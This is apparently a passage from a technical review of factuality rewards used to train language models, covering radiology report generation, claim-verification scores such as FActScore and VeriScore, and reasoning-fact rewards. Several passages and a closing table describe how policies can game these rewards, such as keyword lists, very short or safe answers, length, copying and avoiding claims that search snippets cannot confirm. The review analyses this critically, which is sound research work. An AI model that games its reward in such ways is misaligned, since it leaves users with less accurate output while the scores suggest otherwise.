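Against the earlier reference, "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.", a baseline report of "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." scores 0.50 under RG_E, and a sampled report of "Left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." scores 0.89. The difference is +0.39, so the training step reinforces every word of the sampled report, including "No pneumothorax", which the baseline report also got right. If the two reports are swapped, the difference is −0.39, and the step discourages the correct "No pneumothorax" along with the incorrect "No pleural effusion".

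The overlap score is a single number for the whole report, so training can separate good phrases from bad ones only by averaging over many samples. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism of GRPO for radiology reports, arguing that a report-level reward cannot give precise feedback on each of a report's several findings.

### Mixing fact and fluency terms

A set of matched entities contains no grammar. Delbrouck and colleagues warn that a model trained only on entities and relations will learn to write strings of medical words. All three of the early studies therefore combined the fact reward with two other terms:

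$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{NLL}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{text}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{fact}}.$$

$L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the next-word prediction loss on the radiologist's report and keeps the language fluent. $L_{\text{text}}$ is a reinforcement learning loss that rewards textual similarity to that report, and $L_{\text{fact}}$ is the same kind of loss with the fact score as the reward.

Miura and colleagues set the weights to 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, and used BERTScore to measure text similarity. They chose the 0.01 from four candidates on validation data, but fixed the other two weights to be equal rather than tuning the split between fact and text rewards. Delbrouck and colleagues adopted the same settings. Zhang, Merck and colleagues used weights of 0.03, 0.97 and 0.97. They had found that metrics like BERTScore worked poorly on radiology text, and used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence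 of words that two texts share in the same order.

The likelihood term matters even at a weight of 0.01, because the reinforcement terms are multiplied by a difference between two scores, which is often small, and the likelihood term is not. If a sampled report beats the baseline by 0.05 on both rewards, the reinforcement terms favour that report with a combined weight of about 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. That is only five times the weight on the radiologist's own wording, assuming the code normalises both kinds of term for length in the same way. When the sampled report scores the same as the baseline, only the likelihood term changes the model's weights.

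This term works much like the KL penalty in newer training, but pulls the policy towards the human reports instead of the starting model.

### Settings for GRPO

Current rewards still combine several scores. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, sum RadGraph F1, CheXbert label accuracy and ROUGE-L with equal weights. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) averages the three RadGraph variants and adds CheXbert terms that give rare findings more weight. Zhang, Malon and colleagues sum RadGraph F1, a CheXbert F1 and RaTEScore, which matches entities by vector similarity instead of exact wording.

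The mixture of scores in the reward affects which findings improve. When Zhang, Malon and colleagues left CheXbert out of the reward in a test on a small collection of reports from Indiana, the CheXbert F1 averaged equally over all labels fell from 5.3% to 3.6%. When they included CheXbert, it rose to 6.1%, with little loss in the other scores.

**Group size.** A larger group gives a steadier baseline and is more likely to include a report that mentions an unusual finding. If the policy mentions a certain finding in 5% of its samples, the chance that at least one report in the group mentions it is 23% for a group of 5, 34% for a group of 8, and 96% for a group of 64. The policy can't learn how to find it from a group in which no report mentions it. Groups in radiology tend to be small because every additional report must be generated and scored.

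Within a group of reports, an extractor's mistake on one word can change a score as much as a real difference between two reports does, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify both. Zhang, Malon and colleagues tested their method with and without this division. The average score was higher without it (0.472 versus 0.461), but the CheXbert scores that weight all labels equally were higher with it. *REVA-PO* (2026) compared the spread of several rewards within groups and found that RadGraph F1 was relatively stable but easy to raise with lists of keywords.

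Running the extractor slows training because it has to process every sampled report, although it can process the references once and store the results. For Delbrouck and colleagues, whose model had only 26 million parameters, one epoch of reinforcement learning took 7 to 10 hours, compared with 50 minutes for supervised training. Some of the extra time went into generating the reports. Zhang, Malon and colleagues needed about five days on four A100 graphics processors to cover a quarter of their main dataset. They considered GREEN as a reward because it agrees better with human judgement, but it has to be computed by a language model, and they found it too slow and expensive. They used the faster scores instead, which left GREEN available as a held-out metric.

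Some training objectives include a KL term, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. Zhang, Malon and colleagues keep this term, while the objective that Baba and colleagues state has clipping but no KL term. Where there is a penalty, the effect of its strength $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward, unless the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the scale. For example, adding up three scores instead of averaging them triples the differences in reward, which has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a third. A developer who copies $\beta$ from another project without checking the reward's scale may be using a much weaker penalty than intended.

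### Early results

Delbrouck and colleagues trained on about 152,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR and tested on 2,347 others. The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for their model after supervised training and for the three versions they trained further.

| Training | BLEU-4 | CheXbert F1 | fact_ENTNLI | RG_ER | Strict relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word loss only | 10.5 | 44.8 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 15.3 |
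| RG_E | 11.4 | 59.4 | 42.7 | 32.5 | 21.5 |
| RG_ER | 11.4 | 62.2 | 43.3 | 34.7 | 23.5 |
| Strict relations | 11.6 | 51.4 | 40.9 | 31.6 | 23.8 |

Training on RG_ER raised CheXbert F1 by 17 points and fact_ENTNLI by 16 or 17, while word overlap (BLEU-4) barely changed. Training on the strict reward instead gave slightly higher scores on that reward and on BLEU-4, but CheXbert F1 was 11 points lower.

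They also tested the models on Open-i, the collection of reports from Indiana, without training on it. RG_ER raised CheXbert F1 from 33.1 to 49.1 and BLEU-4 from 11.4 to 13.9. The fact_ENTNLI score is 58.9 in the results table and 55.0 in the text, both well above the 47.1 of Miura and colleagues' best model. So the gains do not depend entirely on learning how the radiologists at one Boston hospital write.

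Overlap with the references remained low in absolute terms. Of the words that the RG_ER model wrote for definitely present observations, 34% matched the reference, up from 27%, and the model found 30% of the reference's words for such observations, up from 16%. It matched none of the references' words for uncertain observations, while the supervised model had matched 3%. For 30% of the words that the radiologists had hedged, the RG_ER model stated the observation as definitely present or absent.

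Miura and colleagues raised CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR from 44.7 to 56.7 with either of their two rewards. That score is an average over five diseases, so it doesn't reflect performance on other conditions, such as pneumonia. The model trained on fact_ENTNLI scored zero on pneumonia, which 424 of the 2,347 test reports contained. Its 81.9% accuracy on that label is what a model would get by never reporting pneumonia.

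### Gains from text similarity alone

Both Zhang, Merck and colleagues and Miura and colleagues also trained models on text similarity without a fact reward, so their results show how much the fact reward added. For the summaries, the metric is F1 averaged over the disease labels.

| Test | Next-word loss only | With text-similarity reward | With fact reward as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Merck and colleagues, Stanford summaries | 55.9 | 63.2 | 64.5 |
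| Zhang, Merck and colleagues, Rhode Island summaries | 69.3 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| Miura and colleagues, MIMIC-CXR reports | 44.7 | 54.9 | 56.7 |

In each case the fact reward added less than two points to what a general measure of text similarity had achieved. With the fact reward and no ROUGE-L, the summaries scored 65.9 and 75.4, so the fact reward was slightly more effective than ROUGE-L on this metric. F1 can hide some of the effect. In Miura and colleagues' study, the reward without the contradiction check raised recall from 67.5 to 73.2 at the same precision, and the reward with the check raised precision from 46.3 to 50.3 at slightly lower recall.

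In their abstract, Miura and colleagues report a gain of 22.1 points over an earlier model, R2Gen. Their model was already about 10 points better than R2Gen after supervised training, before any reinforcement learning. Another 10 points or so came with the BERTScore reward, and the last 2 with the fact reward.

Delbrouck and colleagues also trained with BERTScore but did not report a run with BERTScore alone, so it is unclear how much of their 17-point gain came from the RadGraph reward. The RadGraph reward seems to have mattered, because CheXbert F1 varied from 51.4 to 62.2 with the choice of RadGraph variant, while BERTScore had the same weight in every run.

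One possible reason why rewarding similar wording raises scores on the fact metrics is that training on whole texts corrects habits that next-word training leaves behind. Zhang, Merck and colleagues' summariser wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its outputs before reinforcement learning and in 24% after training on both rewards. Radiologists wrote it in 17%. Another possible reason is that the fact metrics partly measure similarity to the reference, so they rise whenever a model learns to write more like it. We cannot tell from the metrics alone which explanation accounts for more of the gain.

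### Metrics related to the reward

Several of the metrics in these studies are closely related to the reward. RG_E and the strict score use the same extractor as RG_ER. fact_ENTNLI uses a different extractor but also counts matching entities, and it pairs sentences using BERTScore, which was part of the reward. Zhang, Merck and colleagues computed the reward and the evaluation metric with the same labelling program. CheXbert F1 is the most independent measure in the study by Delbrouck and colleagues because it uses a different program and counts diseases instead of words.

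Every automatic metric here, even CheXbert F1, compares the model's output with the radiologist's report. If radiologists tend to leave out old rib fractures, a model that learns to leave them out will improve on all of these metrics. Testing on another hospital's reports helps only if its radiologists have different habits. Because the metrics share a reference, agreement among them is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement among independent metrics would be.

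Disagreement between the metrics is more informative. Baba and colleagues trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, on their mixed reward. On MIMIC-CXR, RadGraph F1 rose from 0.209 to 0.299, but CheXbert F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.502, and GREEN, which was not part of the reward, fell from 0.388 to 0.377.

CheXbert F1 fell even though the reward included the accuracy of CheXbert labels. This may be because a model that never reports a rare disease is almost always right about it, so its accuracy is high, but its F1 for that disease is zero. Zhang, Merck and colleagues had pointed out this difference between accuracy and F1 in 2019. Baba and colleagues got better results by splitting the work among four copies of the model, one each for the left, right and central regions of the chest and one to write the final report. After joint training, RadGraph F1 was 0.316, CheXbert F1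 was 0.556 and GREEN was 0.398. The GREEN score was only 0.010 higher than the untrained model's.

An independent measure can show a larger gain than the measure used for training. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) evaluates a model trained to write records for checking X-ray reports. The model's Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) improved by 4.2 points according to the judge that supplied the training signal. It improved by about 10 points according to a second judge and a rule-based program, neither of which was used in training.

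To learn whether reports became more accurate, someone has to check them against something other than the reference. That could be an expert's reading of the image or a finding from another source, such as a later CT scan.

### Expert readers

Of the early studies, only Zhang, Merck and colleagues had experts compare a model before and after training on a fact reward. Two radiologists ranked summaries of 50 reports without knowing which came from a model and which from a human. They had the full findings to check each summary against. On factual correctness and completeness, the model trained on the reward won 31% of comparisons with its earlier, supervised version, lost 14% and tied the rest. On fluency it won 7% and lost 33%, and one of its summaries ends "atelectasis or aspiration or aspiration". Against the human summaries, it won 23% and lost 28% on facts.

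This is good evidence that the training made the summaries more accurate, but not that the fact reward was responsible, because the radiologists rated only the model trained on both rewards, and training on ROUGE-L alone had produced most of the gain in the automatic metric. The task was also easier than reading an X-ray, since every fact the model needed was in its input text.

The evidence for models that read images is weaker. Miura and colleagues showed two radiologists a report from a new model and one from R2Gen for each of 100 cases, and asked which was factually closer to the reference report. The radiologists preferred the new model in 36.5% of judgements and R2Gen in 12%, and saw no difference in the rest. But this new model was trained with BERTScore alone, and the radiologists were still judging accuracy against the reference.

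Delbrouck and colleagues had two radiologists compare up to 100 pairs of reports while viewing the images. Each pair had one report from the RG_ER model and one from Miura and colleagues' fact_ENTNLI model. On average the radiologists preferred the RG_ER reports, although Delbrouck and colleagues note that these were not systematically better. Both models had trained on a fact reward, so the comparison shows little about what such training adds to supervised training.

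Expert review is still missing or limited in recent work. Zhang, Malon and colleagues list its absence among their limitations. Baba and colleagues had six physicians compare their system's reports with the radiologists' originals on ten cases. The physicians saw the images but didn't know the source of each report, and their votes slightly favored the system. Ten cases are only enough to detect a large difference. The comparison also left out the untrained MedGemma, whose reports the physicians might have rated just as highly.

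A preference for one report over another can also hide errors in both. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), which is about a different method, counts errors directly. Clinicians found at least one incorrect or unsupported statement in each of the 22 reports from the base model and in 20 of 22 from the improved one. The study's standard for a proper test is at least two blinded radiologists, anonymous reports in random order, rules set in advance for settling disagreements, and separate ratings for missed findings, unsupported findings and left-right errors.

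## Scoring answers that have no reference text

Fact-overlap rewards need a human-written text for every input, and most questions that people put to a chatbot come without one. A *claim-support reward* compares the answer with retrieved evidence instead. Suppose a model answers the question "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" with "Bellevue opened in 1738 as an almshouse. It stands on First Avenue in Manhattan. Its story is an inspiring one." The hospital in fact dates from 1736. A typical scorer takes five steps:

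1. An extractor, usually a language model, splits the text into claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. "It stands on First Avenue in Manhattan" becomes "Bellevue Hospital stands on First Avenue in Manhattan".
2. The extractor leaves out whatever nobody could check, here the sentence about an inspiring story.
3. A search engine takes each remaining claim as a query and returns a handful of results.
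4. A *verifier*, usually another language model, reads the results and decides whether they support the claim. Here it accepts the address and rejects the date.
5. The scorer counts. One of the two claims has support, so precision is 0.5.

The extractor could also have split the opening sentence into "Bellevue opened in 1738" and "Bellevue opened as an almshouse". The search results would support the second claim, and precision would be 2/3 for the same answer. So the score depends partly on how finely the extractor divides the answer into claims.

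### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that later scores follow. They asked models for biographies, which consist mostly of checkable statements, and used Wikipedia as the evidence. Their unit is the *atomic fact*, a short statement with one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If $A_y$ is the list of atomic facts in an answer $y$ and $C$ is the knowledge source, the score is

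$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y}\mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,].$$

This measures precision, but it counts the facts that the source supports rather than the facts that are true. It gives every fact the same weight and assumes that the source does not contradict itself. A model's score is the average of $f$ over the questions it answers, so refusals are excluded, and a model that writes less can score higher. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts alongside the score.

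In 2023, human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies a factual precision score of 58%. The score ranged from 80% for the best-known subjects to 16% for the most obscure, and facts late in a biography were less accurate than early ones. Biographies contained between 26 and 41 facts on average, and checking a biography cost about $4. Min and colleagues therefore built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into facts, a retriever finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another language model labels each fact true or false.

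FActScore reports an error below 2% in a model's average score over many answers, where mistakes in opposite directions cancel. No single variant of the verifier came that close for all three models tested. One variant overestimated ChatGPT's score by 17 points but was almost exactly right for the search engine Perplexity. This is more of a problem for a reward than for a leaderboard, because training compares individual answers to the same question. Training also changes the policy's writing, which can change the verifier's bias, so part of a rising reward could come from text that the verifier judges more leniently. With ChatGPT as the verifier, most of the errors were unsupported facts that it accepted.

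SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It replaced Wikipedia with Google Search, rewrote vague claims so that they could stand alone, and added a check for relevance. It also added a kind of recall. Since an open question comes with no list of reference facts, SAFE simply sets a number $K$ of supported claims that counts as complete. With $S$ supported claims in an answer,

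$$R_K = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

The score depends heavily on $K$. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored 73.5 with $K = 64$ because its answers contained fewer facts.

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both earlier methods extract everything, including opinions and trivia. SAFE turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place", and elsewhere extracted "3.2 is a number". Such claims can distort the count. VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims*, each of which describes one event or state with the details of time and place that identify it. The extractor is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns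 without a separate rewriting step. When three human raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

For each claim, VeriScore retrieves up to ten Google results and gives the verifier only their titles, links and snippets. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. Human annotators who judged 320 claims on this basis found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and were inconclusive for the rest. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into one "unsupported" category.

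An unsupported claim is therefore usually one that the snippets do not settle, and it may still be true. In one of their examples, the verifier rejected the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era because no snippet mentioned the two together. A longer search by the researchers did not settle it either. The claims that passed tended to read like an encyclopedia. A policy trained on this score would probably produce more statements that a search snippet repeats almost word for word, and fewer explanations of causes and connections, which snippets seldom state.

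VeriScore also redefined $K$ as the median number of claims that a set of models produce on the same kind of question. For questions from a forum that explains things to laypeople, $K$ was 21. An answer with ten claims, all supported, gets an $F_1@K$ of 0.65, while one with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, gets 0.82. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours longer answers and that this is debatable.

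The method is still used, with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Offline training

Developers first trained on these scores offline. FactTune (Tian and colleagues, 2023) and FLAME (Lin and colleagues, 2024) used automatic factuality scores such as FActScore to build pairs of better and worse answers, then trained on the pairs with DPO. FactAlign (2024) followed SAFE in its evaluation but searched Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively. In many of these early studies, training for precision made answers shorter and less detailed.

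### A reward for long answers

Chen and colleagues describe their method as the first for online reinforcement learning on the factuality of long answers. They presented it at the ICML conference in 2026. The policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and VeriScore counts the claims in the answer only. If $T$ is the number of claims and $F$ the number with support, the reward is

$$R(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } y \text{ is malformed,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[y_{\text{ans}} \succ y_{\text{ref}}] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

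An output is malformed if it lacks the markers that separate reasoning from answer. No well-formed output can score below zero, so getting the format right always raises the reward.

**Precision.** The extra 1 in the denominator of the first term prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also changes which answers score best:

| Supported claims | All claims | Precision | $F/(T+1)$ |
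|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Plain precision would give full marks to an answer with a single safe claim. The smoothing multiplies precision by $T/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the number of claims, so it halves the score of a one-claim answer but lowers the score of a 50-claim answer by only 2%. An answer with a single safe claim then scores about the same as one with 20 claims of which half lack support. The smoothing therefore favours answers with at least several claims, but gives little reason to go from 10 claims to 50.

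The second term rewards detail directly, with diminishing returns. Going from 10 supported claims to 50 adds about 0.015 to the reward at $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 0.15 at $\lambda = 0.1$.

**Relevance.** The third term discourages answers that are accurate but irrelevant. The judge is the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before this training. It writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the policy's, and picks the better one. With $\mu = 0.1$, a win for the policy adds about as much reward as ten percentage points of precision.

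The model behind the headline result was trained with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$, which turned off the explicit detail term. Only the smoothing, and perhaps the judge's preferences, encouraged that model to say more. Chen and colleagues report that their main conclusions also hold at $\lambda = 0.01$.

### Making verification fast enough

The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes per answer because it processes sentences and claims largely one at a time. Chen and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by sending all the sentences to the extractor in one batch and all the claims to the verifier in another, and by running the searches in parallel.

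Their online training used about 4,000 questions with four answers each. Scoring those 16,000 answers one at a time would take 22 days at two minutes each, or 22 hours at five seconds each. To reach the faster speed, they ran the extractor and verifier, both based on a 70-billion-parameter model, on 32 H100 graphics processors, as many as they used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. Gundersen and colleagues scored about 100 times as many texts with tools that need less computation.

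### Results on six benchmarks

Chen and colleagues generated 7,000 training questions with another language model and used 3,000 of them for supervised training. The original model wrote ten answers with reasoning to each of these 3,000, and the answer with the highest precision became the training example. They then trained the model on the remaining questions with either DPO or GRPO. The table gives averages over six benchmarks of questions that call for long answers. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

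| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised training | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

GRPO training with the new reward raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%, with a win rate above 50%. The 23% figure uses a baseline of 23.5 supported claims for the original model, but the paper's separate figures for that model average 24.1, which would make the increase about 20%. Unsupported claims fell from 22 per answer to 11, so the model did more than add safe statements to its answers.

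DPO achieved nearly the same precision as GRPO, but GRPO had a clearly higher win rate. The table doesn't show how much of that advantage came from training online, because the GRPO reward included a judge's preference, whereas the DPO pairs were chosen for precision at similar length. When Chen and colleagues trained online without the relevance term, the win rate also fell below 50%.

The results behind these averages vary by dataset. On LongFact, a set of questions about specific objects, the number of supported claims rose only from 36.8 to 37.2. On the hard part of Factory, whose prompts are difficult even for frontier models, the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 and precision rose by 33 points, but the win rate was only 47%.

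In the sample answers about Bellevue Hospital, for example, the original model invented a founder and an exact founding date, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out the founder and gave the correct year.

Chen and colleagues evaluated with the original VeriScore program and its own fine-tuned models, so the policy cannot have scored well merely by exploiting the language models used in training. But training and evaluation use the same definition of a claim, and both rely on search snippets. If the policy learned to avoid true statements that snippets do not confirm, both scores would rise. Chen and colleagues did not have the answers checked by hand, citing the cost.

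### Rewarding the facts in the reasoning

A *reasoning model* writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Such models can be less accurate than ordinary ones on factual questions. Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without such reasoning. One suspected cause is that training rewards only the final answer, so a chain of thought full of invented facts gets full reward whenever the answer happens to be right. Several groups therefore check the claims in the reasoning itself. They train on questions with short known answers and supply background passages as evidence, so they don't need web search.

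**KnowRL.** Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, use GPT-4o-mini to split the reasoning into atomic facts and check each against passages from a knowledge base. The factual reward is the share with support, between 0 and 1. The total is

$$R = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{correct}} + r_{\text{fact}},$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ is +1 or −1 and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. In the correct format, a wrong answer therefore scores between 0 and 1, a refusal between 2 and 3, and a right answer between 3 and 4. The facts in the reasoning can decide between two wrong answers, but they can never lift a wrong answer above a refusal.

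The results reflect this ordering. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short and difficult factual questions, training a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%. Refusing more often when it doesn't know the answer makes the model more useful, but these figures leave about 1.7% of questions answered correctly, or five questions, both before and after training.

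The factual term contributed little to this change, most of which came from the reward for correct answers and refusals. Training without the factual term still achieved most of the drop, bringing wrong answers down to 60.7%. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, the model trained without it gave fewer wrong answers (41.0%) than the one trained with it (58.3%). When Ren and colleagues kept the factual term and removed the reward for correct answers and refusals, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA was 80.7%, slightly worse than before training. But that version scored best on difficult science questions, at 47.5% compared with 40.9% before training, so checking facts may help reasoning in other ways.

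**FSPO.** Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, work with sentences. A verifier compares each sentence $z_j$ of the reasoning with the evidence and returns +1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if the evidence is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The reward for an output with $N$ sentences is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j),$$

with $R_{\text{answer}}$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Unlike VeriScore, this distinguishes a false statement from one that the evidence does not settle. Reasoning with two entailed and two neutral sentences gets a factual score of 0.5, and reasoning with two entailed and two contradicted sentences gets 0. VeriScore's precision would be 0.5 in both cases if each sentence were one claim.

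FSPO also changes which tokens training reinforces. In ordinary GRPO, every token of an output shares one advantage. FSPO reverses the sign of that advantage for any sentence whose verdict conflicts with it. Suppose an output has an advantage of +0.8 because its answer is right, but one sentence of its reasoning contradicts the evidence. The tokens of that sentence get −0.8 and become less probable, while the rest of the output becomes more probable. A true sentence in an output with a wrong answer similarly gets a positive advantage.

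Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy on HaluEval-QA rose from 48.0% to 83.0%, but the model only has to pick the correct answer from a given pair on that test, so the score does not measure how often the model's own writing is accurate.

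A sentence can contain both a true and a false claim, and the verifier can be wrong. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026) addresses both problems. GPT-4o extracts atomic facts from the reasoning and records which tokens each fact came from, so that the verdict on a fact affects only those tokens. FARCA then converts the verifier's score $h$, between 0 and 1, to a signed score $r = 2h - 1$.

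To estimate how far to trust a verdict, FARCA removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again, which gives a new score $\tilde r$. If the verdict really rested on that sentence, the score should change. If it hardly moves, the verifier may have relied on what sounds plausible. The size of the change sets a weight

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{|r - \tilde r| - 0.16}{0.2}\right),$$

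where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function and 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. The weight scales each fact's contribution to the reward, and also mixes two advantages for the fact's tokens:

$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

For example, suppose a claim has $r = -0.8$ in an output with advantage $A = +0.6$. If removing the key sentence changes the score by 0.6, the weight is 0.90 and the claim's tokens get −0.37, so training discourages them. If the score does not change, the weight is 0.31 and the tokens get +0.27, so training still reinforces them, though less than the rest of the output.

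In a pilot study with 100 questions, Xie and colleagues found that the verdicts of three different verifiers were more accurate when this change was larger. But a claim can also get a low weight when the verifier is right, because removing one of two evidence sentences that state the same fact changes little. A verdict that doesn't depend on the evidence still gets a weight of 0.31.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table shows average scores across SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and the Chinese benchmark HalluQA. "Answer reward" means GRPO with rewards only for format and a correct final answer.

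| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Answer reward, mathematics only | 9.7 | 7.4 |
| Answer reward, mathematics and factual questions | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| KnowRL | 22.7 | 18.0 |
| FSPO | 20.0 | 16.2 |
| FARCA | 25.4 | 20.6 |

Training on mathematics alone roughly halved the scores. Adding factual questions, still without checking the reasoning, raised them above their original level. Compared with that baseline, KnowRL did no better, FSPO did worse, and FARCA scored two to three points higher. As in the early X-ray studies, most of the improvement came from the more general reward.

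Removing either the link between facts and tokens or the reliability weight lowered FARCA's score on Qwen by about one point, so neither explains the whole gain. The developers of FARCA ran the comparison themselves, and the method's absolute scores are low, with a best SimpleQA result of 3.6 F1 out of 100. All four benchmarks use short or multiple-choice answers, so they don't directly test whether checking the reasoning makes long answers more accurate.

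## Comparing fact scores with learned reward models

Fact scores follow a fixed procedure of extracting the facts from a text, checking each one and counting the results. A learned reward model gives the whole text a single number, based on what it learned from examples of better and worse texts. The two overlap because the extractors and verifiers in fact scores are usually trained models too. But a developer can see why a fact score is low by reading the list of unmatched facts, which most learned reward models don't provide.

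### How the alternatives are built

A *preference model* starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Annotators, who may be people or other models, pick the better answer in each pair. Developers then train a network $r_\phi$, usually a language model that outputs one number instead of next-word probabilities, to minimise

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),$$

with the same symbols as in the DPO loss. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the network puts the chance of this choice at 88%, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the gap matters, so the scores have no absolute meaning. The DPO loss has the same form, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio of probabilities in place of $r_\phi$.

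An answer's accuracy affects a learned reward model's training loss only if it affects the annotators' choices. Suppose annotators cannot tell which of two answers is more accurate and pick the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices will score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, so a policy can raise its reward by writing more.

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared a learned preference model for summaries of Reddit posts with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. For each post they sampled many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, so a larger sample meant stronger optimisation. When they used ROUGE, human ratings of the selected summaries peaked sooner and at a lower level than with the learned model. This is early evidence that a simple overlap score can fail under less optimisation pressure than a learned one. But the human ratings measured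 the same kind of preference that the model had learned to predict, and ROUGE doesn't measure factual accuracy.

An *entailment classifier* takes a source document and a generated text and estimates the probability that the document implies the text. Miura and colleagues used such a model to correct individual matches, but its output can also be the whole reward. Roit and colleagues did this for summaries in 2023, and they needed no reference summaries because the classifier compared each summary with the article. Human readers found the trained model's summaries more faithful to the article and more concise. Roit and colleagues were aware that a summary can score well on such a reward by copying a sentence or saying very little, since both make it easy to entail.

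A *prompted judge* is a general language model with instructions for grading. It needs no preference data and can be asked for anything, including a list of errors. If the prompt contains only the question and the answer, the judge has to rely on what it learned in training to check the facts. GREEN also gives its language model the radiologist's report.

*RadCliQ* combines existing scores into an estimate of how many errors an expert would find in an X-ray report. Yu and colleagues (2023) had radiologists count the errors in generated reports, then fitted a weighted sum

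$$\mathrm{RadCliQ}(y) = w_0 + \sum_k w_k\,\frac{s_k(y) - m_k}{d_k}$$

to the counts. The scores $s_k$ are RadGraph F1, BERTScore, BLEU and the similarity of the two reports' CheXbert labels, and $m_k$ and $d_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of each. A lower value is better, so a developer who trains on RadCliQ has to reverse its sign. The radiologists' judgement enters only through a handful of weights. It can change how much each score counts, but an error that none of the four scores registers has no effect on the total.

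| Score | What it compares the text with | Main source of noise | Cost per text | Typical exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact overlap | Reference text | Paraphrase, extractor mistakes | Low | Very short reports, keyword lists |
| Claim support | Retrieved evidence | Evidence that does not settle a claim | High, often dozens of searches | Safe or irrelevant claims |
| Preference model | Nothing beyond the prompt | Annotators who did not check the facts | Low | Length, confident tone |
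| Entailment classifier | Source document | Sentences that mix true and false claims | Low | Copying, saying little |
| Prompted judge | Whatever the prompt contains | Inconsistent grades, false beliefs | Medium | Length, repetition |
| RadCliQ | Reference text | Errors in its four component scores | Low to medium | Radiologists' usual wording |

A learned reward model can detect qualities that a fact score doesn't measure, such as whether an answer addresses the question or whether a sentence makes sense. However, its errors can be harder to find because nobody wrote down the rule it follows.

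### One X-ray model, four rewards

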